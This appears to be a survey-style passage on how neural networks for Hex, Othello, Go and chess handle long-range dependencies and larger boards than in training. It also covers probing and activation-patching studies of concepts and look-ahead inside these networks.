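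MoHex combines Monte Carlo tree search with hand-made patterns and mathematical theorems that rule out useless moves. Gao, Hayward and Müller (2017), in *Move Prediction using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in Hex*, trained a network on games MoHex 2.0 had played against itself, and used the network's predictions to guide MoHex's search. These were self-play games, but MoHex already had a great deal of Hex knowledge built in.

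One of the networks that Keller and colleagues compared takes its name and design from *A Transferable Neural Network for Hex* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2018). The network in that paper was meant to learn on one board size and play on another, so almost none of its weights depend on the size of the board. It has an initial convolution followed by ten residual blocks, each with two convolutions. The input records only the black stones, the white stones, the empty cells and the player to move. A border of extra stones around the board, coloured according to which player owns each side, marks the sides each player must join, much as the terminals do in the graph.

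Gao, Yan and colleagues trained this network on MoHex games and put it into MoHex's search in place of some of the hand-made knowledge. The table gives the resulting program's win percentage against MoHex 2.0 after 100 passes through the training data, with both programs running 10,000 simulations per move. In the last column, the network only suggested moves, and the search evaluated positions with MoHex's own simulated games.

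| Board size | Trained on 13×13 | Trained on 9×9 | Trained on 9×9, suggesting moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 67.9 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| 10×10 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 70.5 |
| 11×11 | 76.4 | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| 12×12 | 75.7 | 58.0 | 67.4 |
| 13×13 | 74.9 | 54.1 | 63.5 |

The network trained on 13×13 did well on every smaller board. The one trained on 9×9 got weaker as the board grew, mostly because its evaluations became less reliable. On 13×13 it did better when it only suggested moves and did not evaluate positions. Perhaps a good move often looks the same on a larger board, while the value of a position depends on whether a connection reaches all the way across. Further training on 13×13 games quickly closed the gap. After ten passes through the data, the 9×9 network won 72.4 per cent of its games. A network starting from random weights needed more than forty passes to reach that level.

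### Three networks trained on 11×11

Keller and colleagues trained all three networks by self-play for 110 hours on 11×11 boards, without using MoHex games. They used deep Q-learning, with no search to correct wrong estimates.

The graph network has 15 GraphSAGE layers. Each layer combines the numbers from a node's neighbours, typically by averaging them, then multiplies the result by one set of weights and the node's own numbers by another, and adds the two. Information can therefore travel up to 15 links. This is enough to cover an empty 11×11 board, where no two nodes are more than 12 links apart if paths can run through the terminals. On an empty 25×25 board, opposite corners can be 26 links apart, so information can pass between them only after stones have shortened the path to 15 links or fewer.

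The Gao network in the comparison is fully convolutional. In the original design, its 21 convolutional layers can carry information 21 cells in every direction, more than twice the 10 steps needed to cross an 11×11 board. Every cell can influence every other on boards up to 22×22. On a 25×25 board, only cells near opposite edges are too far apart to influence each other.

U-Net is a convolutional design from medical imaging. It repeatedly shrinks the image to a coarser grid, processes it there, and enlarges it again, using direct connections from earlier layers to restore fine detail. After the network halves the grid's width twice, one 3×3 convolution covers an area 12 cells wide on the original board. A U-Net can therefore move information across the board in far fewer layers than the Gao network, but the coarse grid blurs exact positions, so a chain broken by one blue stone may look much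 like an unbroken one.

### The distant-cell problems

The test has 72 problems on boards from 8×8 to 25×25. They come in pairs whose positions differ in the colour of a distant stone, so a move that wins in one is wasted in the other. A player that ignores the distant stone therefore gets at least 36 of the 72 problems wrong.

| Player | Errors out of 72 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the distant stone, otherwise perfect | 36 | 50% |
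| U-Net | 36 | 50% |
| Gao network | 31 | 43% |
| Graph network | 1 | 1.4% |

U-Net's score is exactly what a player would get by ignoring the distant stone. It could also have responded to the stone in some pairs and made extra mistakes in others, but overall its ability to move information quickly across the board did not help. The Gao network did slightly better, with fewer than 36 errors. To get its score, it must have solved both problems in at least five pairs, so the distant stone sometimes influenced its move correctly. It still got more than two in five problems wrong.

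Some of the Gao network's errors were on 11×11 boards, the size it had trained on. Its receptive field more than covers that board, so limited reach cannot explain these errors. A convolutional network could also do the calculation by marking the stone that touches the far side and having each layer pass the mark to the next stone of the same colour. This takes about one layer per stone, so 21 layers are enough for a straight chain across an 11×11 board, although a long winding chain could need more. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training did not produce them, or did not do so reliably.

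Self-play on Hex gives a network some direct evidence about winning moves, because every game ends with one, and in Q-learning that move gets the real reward instead of an estimate. But the network may rarely see positions where the same move looks just as good locally and fails because of one distant stone. Without such examples, it can do well by judging how strong the chain looks near the move. Wu's experiments with ladders suggest testing this explanation by training the same convolutional network directly to predict which stones belong to one chain. If it learned this easily, the problem would be the self-play games used for training.

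The constructed positions may also differ more from the convolutional networks' training inputs than from the graph network's. A convolutional network receives every stone of a long, bare chain that would rarely occur in a real game. The graph omits the chain and has a node near the winning move that is linked to both terminals, a pattern that appeared at the end of every training game Red won. Control pairs with the deciding stone close to the move would show how much the distance itself matters.

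### Playing whole games

When the networks played each other, the Gao network beat the graph network on most board sizes, but it weakened on boards much larger than the 11×11 board it had trained on. The graph network was therefore not the better player overall, despite its success with distant stones, at least after 110 hours of training. The networks may also have trained on different numbers of games in the same time, since they may run at different speeds.

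Keller and colleagues found that the graph network was worse at recognising local patterns, probably because of how its layers are designed. A convolution has separate weights for each direction, so it can easily distinguish two red stones on opposite sides of a cell from two stones next to each other. A GraphSAGE layer combines all of a node's neighbours in the same way, regardless of direction, so it has to infer their arrangement from the links among them, which contraction may have changed. Hex players rely heavily on templates, small arrangements of stones and empty cells that guarantee a connection whatever the opponent does. A template looks the same anywhere on the board, which suits convolution.

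Demer and Selinger point out that every Hex position corresponds to a Shannon game on a planar graph in which up to three hyperedges meet at each node, and that every such game corresponds to a Hex position. But most of these positions would never arise in a normal game of Hex, and someone who plays Hex well would not necessarily play them well. Converting the board to a graph makes the network's task more general than playing Hex, so the network may lose some of the regularity that is built into a convolutional network.

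The Gao network's weakness on much larger boards fits the finding by Gao, Yan and colleagues that their own network's evaluations transferred badly from 9×9 to 13×13. A player trained by Q-learning relies entirely on evaluations. In their experiments, a search of 10,000 simulations could make up for some of the errors, but the networks trained by Q-learning had no search.

Keller and colleagues also trained the networks on a fixed set of examples instead of through self-play, and compared how much they overfit, that is, how much better they did on the training examples than on new ones. The graph network overfit less, which is an advantage when training data are scarce. The result is less relevant to self-play, where the program keeps generating new positions and has less opportunity to memorise old ones.

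Other programs show that convolutional networks can play Hex well. In *Polygames*, Cazenave and colleagues trained a fully convolutional network with global pooling from zero by self-play, and beat strong human players at 19×19 Hex. KataHex, an adaptation of KataGo, became a standard opponent for new methods. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), none of the paper's own players won a game against it on 13×13, even with 1,600 simulations per move. Both programs use search, which finds an immediate win as soon as it tries the move, because the rules then end the game. Their networks could therefore fail many of the distant-cell problems without the programs losing many games as a result.

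### Does the graph network have a "general understanding"?

Keller and colleagues take the graph network's single error as a sign that it has gained a "general understanding" of long-range dependencies. It stayed accurate on boards more than twice as wide as the ones it trained on, where a network that had memorised whole positions would have failed. But the 72 problems all have the same basic shape, so a network that has learned one simple rule could solve all of them. The problems average four per board size, or two pairs, across the 18 sizes from 8×8 to 25×25.

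The graph already encodes most of that rule. If a move wins immediately, its node is linked to both terminals, and one of the network's 15 layers is enough to detect this. As the test boards get larger, the distance between the winning move and the deciding stone grows on the board but not in the graph. The near-perfect score on 25×25 therefore shows that the network can recognise the same short pattern in a larger graph, but not that it can carry information over a greater distance.

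Graph networks are not always good at carrying information over long distances. *IGNN-Solver* (2024) reports an experiment on artificial chains of nodes, where a network has to sort every node into one of two classes using information that appears only at one end. Two common graph networks with two rounds of message passing could not make useful predictions for nodes farther from that end, and adding more rounds did not help much. Networks that keep passing messages until the values settle did well on longer chains. The training set had only 20 nodes, so a network with more data might do better. But a Hex chain with its stones left in place presents a very similar problem, and an ordinary graph network might do poorly on it.

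A good control would be a graph network that receives the plain hexagonal grid, with every stone still present as a node and its colour as an input. If this network also solved nearly all the problems, message passing would explain much of the success. If its errors rose to around 36, the contraction would explain it. One could also give the Gao network NeuroHex's extra inputs, which mark the groups connected to each side. In the 5×5 example, the red stone on b3 would then carry a mark for the right side when e3 is red and no mark when e3 is blue. Because b3 is next to a3, a convolution could easily use this information. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* instead adds attention, which in one 19×19 Hex position picked out the stones that formed the winning connection.

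A harder test would use dependencies that run through empty cells, which contraction does not shorten. Ladders in Hex are an example. Suppose Red has a stone on the second row from one of Red's own sides and threatens to reach the edge. Blue blocks on the first row, Red extends along the second row with the same threat, and Blue has to block again. The two lines of stones run along the edge until they reach the corner or a red stone that lets Red connect. Whether Red should start the ladder can depend on that stone, perhaps ten cells away. When the ladder starts, the cells in between are empty, so they all remain in the graph. The terminal offers a shortcut because it is linked to every empty cell along the edge, but it mixes information from all of them, and the network would have to work out which cell the stone is near. Solving such problems on several board sizes would be much better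 evidence of a general understanding.

Keller and colleagues also built GraphAra, a version of their player with tree search. It first learned from games played by MoHex, so it benefited from that program's patterns and theorems from the start. GraphAra's strength can show that a graph network guides search well, but not that it learned to handle distant cells from self-play alone.

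## Larger boards than in training: Othello and other games that scale

In the Hex experiment, the graph kept the relevant distances short however large the board was. Researchers who enlarged Othello boards kept every square in place, so the extra distance remained in the network's input.

An Othello move can flip discs in eight directions. In the earlier 8×8 example, the effect of Black's move on a1 depended on h1, at the other end of the row. On a 20×20 board, the same row can hold 18 white discs between its ends, and whether they flip depends on a square 19 squares from the move.

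Changing the board size is therefore an unusually clean distribution shift, because the rules stay the same, the positions come from ordinary play, and the experimenter can make the lines as long as they like. However, a full game takes 60 moves on 8×8 and 252 on 16×16, and the share of squares on the edge falls from 44 to 23 per cent. Corner discs can never be flipped, so a network that has learned the value of corners and edges on a small board may misjudge them on a large one.

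Search also makes the network's task easier. When search tries a1, the program's rules code flips the row before the network evaluates the new position, so the network doesn't have to predict which discs will turn. It still has to give a1 enough probability for search to try it.

### Self-play on the standard board

*OLIVAW* (Norelli and Panconesi, 2021) describes an Othello program that closely follows AlphaGo Zero's design and was trained on free cloud computers. The network's input contains only the two players' discs. In 30 days the program played about 50,000 games against itself, roughly one per cent of AlphaGo Zero's total. To get more out of each game, Norelli and Panconesi also trained the network on positions that the search visited often but that never occurred in the game, using the search's estimate as the value target.

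OLIVAW lost 2–1 to the former world champion Michele Borassi when searching 1,000 positions per move. A slightly earlier version had beaten the Italian champion, Alessandro Di Mattei, 4–0. Norelli and Panconesi also tested OLIVAW against Edax, a leading Othello engine. OLIVAW searched 10,000 positions per move and lost a ten-game series 5.5–4.5 to a version of Edax that searched about two million.

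Self-play can thus reach the level of top human players in standard Othello without human games or strategic features. The network needs search to reach this level, since Norelli and Panconesi describe it alone as a rather weak player. Their results contain little evidence about how the network handles distant squares. OLIVAW's convolutions reach 21 squares in each direction, far more than an 8×8 board requires. OLIVAW failed to foresee the decisive 43rd move in its last game against Borassi, but Norelli and Panconesi do not link the mistake to a distant disc.

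In an earlier match, Di Mattei beat a version of OLIVAW that lost winning positions in the last few moves. A likely cause is that many of its training games had stopped early, when one side's estimate fell low enough to resign. Norelli and Panconesi then had the program play every training game to the end. The 4–0 win came after this change, but also after more training.

### ScalableAlphaZero

*Train on Small, Play the Large* (Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduces ScalableAlphaZero, a program designed to learn on small boards and play on large ones. It keeps AlphaZero's search and training loop but replaces the convolutional network with a graph network, which has no weights tied to particular squares.

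Every square is a node whose single input is 1 for a dark disc, −1 for a light disc and 0 if the square is empty. Links join each square to its horizontal and vertical neighbours, but not its diagonal ones. An extra node, which starts at 0, is linked to every square so that information can cross the board quickly. Apart from this extra node, the graph is close to the plain-grid graph that would make a good control in Hex.

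The network has three message-passing layers of a type called a graph isomorphism network. In each layer, a node v with numbers h(v) computes

h′(v) = MLP((1 + ε) · h(v) + the sum of h(u) over all neighbours u),

where MLP is a small fully connected network and ε is a constant that sets how much the node's own numbers count. After the third layer, the network joins together each node's input and its outputs from all three layers, and passes them through two more fully connected layers, separately for each node. It then computes a score for playing on each square, and obtains the value by averaging a second score over all nodes.

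Whenever its search reaches a new position, ScalableAlphaZero also runs the same network on several subgraphs, each containing only some of the board's squares. It combines their move probabilities with those from the full board but takes the value from the full board alone. The number of subgraphs is half the board's width. On a 16×16 board there are eight, each with roughly 170 to 225 of the 256 squares.

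The Othello version trained for three days on one graphics processor, playing each game on a randomly chosen board size from 5×5 to 8×8. Because the network treats all directions alike, Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv could leave out the rotated and reflected copies of positions, which made training about five times as fast.

### Results on 16×16 and 20×20

The main opponents were a greedy player and AlphaZero players that had trained on the large board. In Othello, the greedy player chooses moves by the difference in disc count. This is a beginner's strategy, because an opponent can easily flip back discs won early. The AlphaZero players used a convolutional network and trained for about ten times as long as ScalableAlphaZero. Scores are averages over 100 games, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

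| Othello player | Against greedy, 16×16 | Against AlphaZero, 16×16 | Against AlphaZero, 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScalableAlphaZero | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| The same without subgraphs | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Move probabilities from subgraphs only | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Small convolutional network applied to sub-boards | – | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| ScalableAlphaZero trained on 16×16 for three days | 0.32 | – | – |
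| AlphaZero trained on 16×16 for three days | 0.44 | – | – |

ScalableAlphaZero had never played on either board size before these games. Its score against the greedy player stayed above 0.75 on all the sizes tested, up to about 20×20, and peaked on a size outside its training range. Since the greedy player follows the same rule on every board, these scores are the best evidence that the program's skill carries over to larger boards.

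The scores against AlphaZero are harder to interpret. On 16×16, ScalableAlphaZero won narrowly with the subgraphs and lost without them. Using them means running its network nine times for every new position, whereas AlphaZero runs its own once. On 20×20 it won either way, but its opponent may simply have been weaker. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv used a shallower network than the original AlphaZero's because they were short of computing power. On 16×16, their AlphaZero needed four to five days of training to match the greedy player, and 28 days to match the score that the graph network had reached in three.

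Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how quickly the computation needed for training grows with board size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style Hex networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with separate networks for each size, and compared them with a program that plays perfectly on all of these boards. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, and the computation needed to improve on random play at all by four. Results on the small boards predicted the computation needed on the larger ones well. The growth rate may be different for Othello, and Jones did not test boards larger than 9×9. But if the computation needed rises at all steeply, the same amount of training computation produces a much weaker player on 20×20 than on 16×16, which would raise ScalableAlphaZero's score without any improvement in its own play.

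The bottom two rows of the table also suggest that the computation needed for training explains much of the result. The same graph network did far worse after three days of training on 16×16 than after three days on small boards, although the large board gave it direct experience of long lines. Small-board games are shorter and take less computation, so the program can play many more of them. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) reports the same problem in its own comparisons across many board games. Its models for larger boards tended to get fewer rounds of training because the network ran more slowly, the rules took longer to compute and games lasted longer.

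Players that use only parts of the board scored poorly at Othello, and Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv conclude that the game depends on global relationships. The small convolutional network is the better evidence, because it gets no information from outside its sub-board. It scored 0.10 against AlphaZero in 16×16 Othello but 0.74 in 17×17 Gomoku, where five stones in a row win on a board of any size. The subgraph player is a less useful comparison, because its subgraphs contain most of the squares.

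The full program won every Gomoku game against AlphaZero on 17×17 and 19×19 boards. In Go, after three days of training on boards up to 9×9, it won about 68 per cent of games on 9×9 and 77.5 per cent on 15×15. The AlphaZero opponents had trained for 20 days on 9×9 and 10 days on 15×15.

### How much three layers can carry

Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv did not test how far information travels through their network, so the limits described below are inferred from its design.

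Without the extra node, three layers carry information across three links, which is three squares along a row but only one along a diagonal, because each diagonal step takes two links. A square can therefore receive information from at most 25 squares, counting itself, or about a tenth of a 16×16 board. Even in an Othello line of five discs, information can't get from one end to the other.

The extra node connects any two squares in two steps, but it adds up what it receives and sends the same totals to every square. In the first layer, it adds up the input numbers, which gives the number of dark discs minus the number of light ones. In the second, it adds up summaries of each square and its immediate neighbours. In the a1 example, these totals can show that Black has more discs, or that a certain local pattern is common, but not that the black disc is on h1 rather than h8.

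The network loses direction locally as well, as the Hex graph network does, because each layer only adds up a square's neighbours. In the first layer, a dark neighbour and a light neighbour cancel out, giving the same total as two empty squares. Later layers can recover some of the lost information, but Othello's flipping rule depends on straight lines, and the network has no direct way to detect them.

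The program can still play well because search works out the legal moves and which discs each one flips. The value output also suits Othello. The player with more discs wins, so an average over the squares means the same thing on a board of any size. In Hex, where a single chain decides the game, evaluations transferred badly to larger boards.

The scores come from a program that used 100 search simulations per move, and Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv do not report how the network plays without search. Jones shows that in 9×9 Hex, ten times as much training made up for using about a fifteenth of the search at play time, down to a single evaluation with no further search. Two programs of equal strength can therefore differ greatly in how much their networks have learned.

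### The 350×350 boards

Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv examined the network directly in one experiment. They constructed Othello boards with the same arrangement of discs in every size from 6×6 to 350×350. On each board they picked a good move in the top-left corner, which captures all the opponent's discs in the first column, and a bad move in the bottom-right corner, which captures nothing. They recorded the numbers the network computed for each of the two squares and reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. The good and bad moves formed separate groups, apart from a few outliers, even on the largest boards.

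They take this as evidence that the network encodes the structure of the moves. The result shows that its internal numbers remain meaningful on a board almost 2,000 times the area of the largest one in training. But the two moves are in different corners with different discs around them, and the network could tell them apart by those nearby discs alone, since a corner move that captures a column must have an enemy disc right next to it.

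A stricter version would use the same corner twice and change only the square at the far end of the column. The move captures the whole line if that square holds the player's disc, but captures nothing in that direction if it is empty. The network would probably fail this test, because its three layers cannot carry the difference along a column of hundreds of squares, and the extra node could pick up only a slight change in the totals. Removing the extra node and repeating the matches would also be informative, but none of the published comparisons does this.

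### Transformers and a graph of chess moves

If short reach were the main obstacle, attention should help on boards of any size. *AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2024) replaces AlphaZero's convolutional network with a transformer, which is built from attention layers and treats each square as a token. The network adds a learned list of numbers to each token to mark its square, and stretches or shrinks the full set of lists to fit the board.

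Fujita trained separate networks on a small and a large version of three games, then had them play on both sizes without further training. In the third game, Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. The table gives Elo ratings for the basic AlphaViT network. Ratings are comparable only within the same game and board size.

| Game (small and large board) | On the large board, trained there | On the large board, trained on the small one | On the small board, trained there | On the small board, trained on the large one |
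|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello (6×6, 8×8) | 2,017 | 1,482 | 1,963 | 1,819 |
| Gomoku (6×6, 9×9) | 1,966 | 1,553 | 1,764 | 1,645 |
| Connect Four (5×4, 7×6) | 1,846 | 1,202 | 1,751 | 1,517 |

Networks transferred much worse to larger boards than to smaller ones. In Othello, a network moved to a board with two extra rows and columns rated 535 points below one trained at that size, which gives it an expected score of less than 5 per cent against that network. It still rated above a tree search with 400 simulations and no network, at 1,373. In Connect Four, the small-board network rated below even a 100-simulation search with no network.

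Attention gave the network full reach on both boards, so limited reach can't explain the losses. One possible cause is the stretching of positions. A corner keeps its position after stretching, but neighbouring squares get position numbers that are closer together than in training, which could confuse a network that has learned to recognise adjacent squares by those numbers. The losses also don't follow the length of the dependencies, since the largest drop was in Connect Four, where lines are only four discs long.

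A network trained on the large-board versions of all three games at once rated 1,910 on 8×8 Othello but only 1,090 on 6×6. The network trained only on 8×8 Othello rated 1,819 on 6×6. There was no such difference in Gomoku. The lack of small-board training, which Fujita points out, cannot by itself explain the gap in Othello, because the single-game network had not trained on small boards either.

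Fujita also tried fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a network on the new board size. In Gomoku and Othello, networks that started from 200 rounds of small-board training did better on the large board than networks that started from random weights, especially early on. In Connect Four there was little or no benefit. Fine-tuning is a much easier test than playing on an unseen size, because the old weights only have to be a better starting point than random ones, and the network can correct its mistakes about distance as it trains.

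Rigaux and Kashima (2024), in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, report both kinds of result for a chess network called AlphaGateau. They too use a graph with one node per square, but their links represent possible moves. A rook on a1 could move to a8 on an empty board, so those squares are direct neighbours, and the link records the direction and distance. Other inputs mark which pieces could make the move and whether it is legal in the current position, so ordinary code has already checked whether anything blocks the line. As with the Hex graph, the designers used the rules to shorten distances in the graph. Unlike ScalableAlphaZero's extra node, this graph also preserves direction.

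After training only on a 5×5 version of chess, the AlphaGateau network reached 807 Elo on the full 8×8 board, on a scale where the average of all the tested players was 1,000. A small AlphaZero network reached 667 after 500 rounds on 8×8, but Rigaux and Kashima had not tuned that baseline carefully. Fine-tuning on 8×8 raised AlphaGateau's rating to 1,181 after a couple of rounds and 1,876 after a hundred. This didn't clearly save time, since a smaller AlphaGateau network trained from scratch on 8×8 was about as good after a similar amount of computing time. The researchers trained each model only once.

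In one 8×8 game, the network trained on 5×5 boards seemed to undervalue a knight on move 14. Rigaux and Kashima suggest that it learned this from the 5×5 board, where knights have less room and are worth less. This mistake is unrelated to whether information can cross the board.

### KataGo on boards it never saw

KataGo trains on different board sizes, so its network can learn how size matters. In the main run that Wu describes, 37.5 per cent of self-play games were on 19×19 at first, rising to half after two days. The rest were on boards from 9×9 to 18×18, with larger boards more common. The network's pooling layers also include an average multiplied by (b − 14)/10, where b is the board's width, which lets the network learn adjustments that grow or shrink with the board.

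Later KataGo networks were trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19. A post in *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, announcing a version of the program for boards up to 29×29, says that these networks seem to work acceptably there without extra training. According to Friday9i in the forum thread *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*, the standard network plays strongly up to 25×25 and makes occasional errors up to 30×30, such as passing too early or playing pointless moves on the first line. Errors become frequent between 30×30 and 40×40, and beyond that the network needs almost constant supervision. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page likewise says that the official networks "start to behave nonsensically" on boards with sides in the 30s.

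Distance alone can't explain this pattern. Friday9i was surprised to find that the standard network plays quite well on a 7×50 board, where opposite ends are 49 steps apart. That board has 350 points, close to the 361 of a 19×19 board, so the total number of points may hurt the network's play more than the length of the board does.

Wu's pooling formulas suggest one way this could happen. The part of the network that estimates the winner and the score uses an average multiplied by ((b − 14)² − 10)/100 instead of a maximum. On the training sizes, from 9×9 to 19×19, this multiplier stays between −0.10 and 0.15. On 29×29 it is 2.15, about fourteen times the largest value in training. If later networks keep the formula, their score estimates on large boards depend on inputs far outside the training range, and a program that misjudges the score might well pass too early. This is only a partial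 explanation, because the multiplier is already 1.11 on 25×25, where the network still plays strongly.

Further training fixed most of the problem. Friday9i trained a KataGo network for more than a year on boards up to 50×50, starting from the official weights. With 1,000 visits per move on 29×29, the new network won 395 games, drew one and lost nine against a standard network. On 25×25 it was about 200 Elo stronger. It still made some scoring errors on boards larger than 37×37.

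About 85 per cent of Friday9i's training data still came from KataGo's ordinary games, and the network became slightly stronger on 19×19 as well. Another KataGo network, fine-tuned for months only on 9×9 positions, became one of the strongest on 9×9 but, according to KataGo's page, lost its ability to evaluate other board sizes.

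## Inside the network: concepts in Hex and look-ahead in chess

Researchers have examined activations inside trained networks, mainly in Hex and chess, to separate what a network has learned from what search adds. In Hex, they trained probes to detect patterns that human players learn, then tested whether the program used those patterns to win. In chess, they changed the activations on single squares, which can show that a network's move depends on information it has stored about another square.

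### How a probe works

To probe a Hex network for a pattern of stones, a researcher records one layer's activations, a list of numbers h, on boards with and without the pattern. A linear probe computes w · h + b and predicts that the pattern is present if the result is above zero. Training the probe adjusts only w and b. Its accuracy on new boards measures how easily a linear probe can detect the pattern from that layer. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applied this method to AlphaZero's chess network and found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from its activations, although the network was trained without human games.

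Most probes are linear because a weighted sum can't do much computation. On the raw board, it can add up the evidence from each cell, but it can't detect two stones in a particular relative position anywhere on the board. If a linear probe finds that pattern in a later layer, the network has probably computed it. A failed probe is weaker evidence because, as *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) points out, a network may store knowledge in a form that no linear probe can read.

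A probe can also be accurate for reasons unrelated to the pattern. If boards with the pattern tend to have more stones near one edge, the probe can learn to count those stones. Researchers can check for this by probing an untrained network, or by rearranging the cells of every board in the same way before giving the boards to the trained network. The rearranged boards contain the same information but make no sense as Hex positions, so a probe that still does well isn't relying on what the network learned about Hex.

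Even with good controls, a probe can't show that the network uses the information. For example, one of a layer's numbers could be 1 when the pattern is present and 0 otherwise, while every later calculation gives that number a weight of zero. A probe would detect the pattern perfectly from that number, but changing it would have no effect on the move.

### Nine concepts in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed the strongest of several 9×9 Hex agents that Jones had trained for his scaling study. The agent's network has eight layers of 512 neurons. Searching 64 nodes per move, the agent won 92 per cent of its games as first player against MoHex.

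The network is fully connected and receives the board as a flat list of cells, so its design doesn't favour nearby cells over distant ones, and it had to learn which cells are neighbours. Lovering and colleagues compared the first-layer weights of different cells and found that, late in training, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. This structure first appeared about halfway through training, around the same time as more complex patterns, so the network did not learn the shape of the board before it learned strategy.

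The probes covered nine concepts from guides for human players.

| Concept | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Bridge | Two stones that share two empty neighbours; if the opponent takes one, the player connects through the other |
| Crescent, trapezoid, span | Three larger patterns that guarantee a connection in the middle of the board |
| Edge template | A stone that can reach a nearby edge whatever the opponent does |
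| Bottleneck | A ladder that the defender can stop |
| Ladder escape | A stone ahead of a ladder that lets the attacker get through |
| Dead cell | An empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever colour fills it |
| Captured cells | Empty cells that one player effectively owns; if the opponent enters one, a reply in another makes the first one dead |

On the 5×5 board described earlier, red stones on c3 and d1 form a bridge through c2 and d2. Blue can take only one of those cells at a time, so Red can treat the two stones as connected.

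Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept, about 2,000 for training the probes and 500 for testing them. For boards with the concept, they placed its pattern at different points on an empty board and added random enemy stones. For boards without it, they scattered the pattern's stones. They made two versions of each concept. In the long-term version, the pattern stands alone. In the short-term version, further stones connect it to the player's edges, so using it is enough to win. The local pattern is the same in both versions, but its importance depends on whether a chain reaches across the board.

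For each layer, they trained one set of probes on the real boards and another on boards with rearranged cells. They call the difference in accuracy between the two sets "selectivity". If the probes were right on 95 per cent of real boards and 60 per cent of rearranged ones, selectivity would be 35 percentage points.

Selectivity was high for the short-term concepts, slightly lower for the long-term ones, and lower still for dead and captured cells. The ladder concepts show why the control is necessary. Probes detected them easily, but selectivity was low because the probes also did well on the rearranged boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders are easy to detect because they occur only along the edges and so have fewer possible arrangements. The low selectivity limits the evidence on long-range structure, since a ladder escape is the concept in the set that most clearly involves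 a stone some distance from the fight.

### Using the concepts to win

Lovering and colleagues built 100 positions for each concept to test whether the agent used it. In the bridge test, the agent's chain crosses the board except for one bridge. The opponent plays in one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the agent has to play in the other. The opponent's chain also reaches the bridge from both sides, so a wrong reply loses the game.

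The tests have to be this strict because the agent gets no extra reward for winning quickly. Lovering and colleagues continued a self-play game 100 times from one won position, and the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of those continuations. If a test gave the agent time to win later, a slow win would look like a failure to understand the bridge.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven concepts that help a player connect. It was also tested on whether it avoided playing in dead and captured cells for the rest of the game, and it failed in about 25 per cent of cases. It may still have recognised these cells. When the agent is already winning, a wasted move usually doesn't change the result, so training does little to discourage it.

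The bridge tests show that the agent can complete a connection, but not that it checks the far end of the chain. The chain always reaches both edges, so a player who answered every intrusion into a bridge without looking at the rest of the board would pass. Keller and colleagues' distant-cell problems are much stricter, because the colour of the distant stone changes within each pair. The dead-cell tests have a similar limit, because whether a cell is dead can depend on the whole board, but Lovering and colleagues used only small patterns in which the surrounding stones determine the answer.

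### Search finds the concepts first

The agent began to pass more of the behavioural tests about halfway through training. Its results improved earlier when its search chose the move than when its policy network did. Results on the behavioural tests also began to improve before probe accuracy did, counting a rise of 5 per cent over the starting value as an improvement. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search discovers the concepts and the network learns them later by learning to predict the search's choices.

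This is how the AlphaZero training loop should work, but the forced positions make the task easy for search. In the bridge test, the correct reply ends the game, so search can find it by trying the move and applying the rules, without representing a bridge. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that all the tests could reduce to the simpler task of stopping an opponent who is about to win. The order is therefore good evidence that search finds winning moves before the network does, but weaker evidence that search finds bridges or crescents as such.

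The change was also less sudden than it looks from the pass rates. During training, the score that search gave the correct move began to stand out before it was high enough for the agent to choose that move.

Probes for the long-term concepts were most accurate in the middle layers, and probes for the short-term concepts in the last ones. The same was true in networks with only two and four layers. Lovering and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that detecting that a pattern connects to both edges requires more information from across the board, which may take more layers to gather. The other is that information that determines the next move may need to be close to the output.

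A probe on the last layers could do well by reading the network's estimate of who is winning, rather than by detecting the pattern. In the short-term version of the test boards, a board with the pattern intact is nearly won, and scattering the pattern's stones usually breaks the winning chain. Comparing intact and scattered boards that are equally close to a win would help to separate the two explanations. Lovering and colleagues did not change any activations to test whether the agent's moves depended on them, a limitation they acknowledge.

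### Testing look-ahead in chess

In chess, a good move often works only because of a later move to a different square. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero takes such later moves into account when it runs without search. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. To find the knight move by looking ahead, the network has to connect g6 with the rook's later move to h4.

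Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess and kept those that were difficult for a much smaller network but that Leela solved. The small network had to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of no more than 10 per cent, and the opponent's expected reply at least 50 per cent, because a probe can't predict the third move if the second is unpredictable. Leela had to give each of the player's correct moves at least 50 per cent. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained.

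They then used activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes after which Leela rated the original solution as a bad move but which had little effect on the small network, so that the difference would involve more than an obvious threat. They copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

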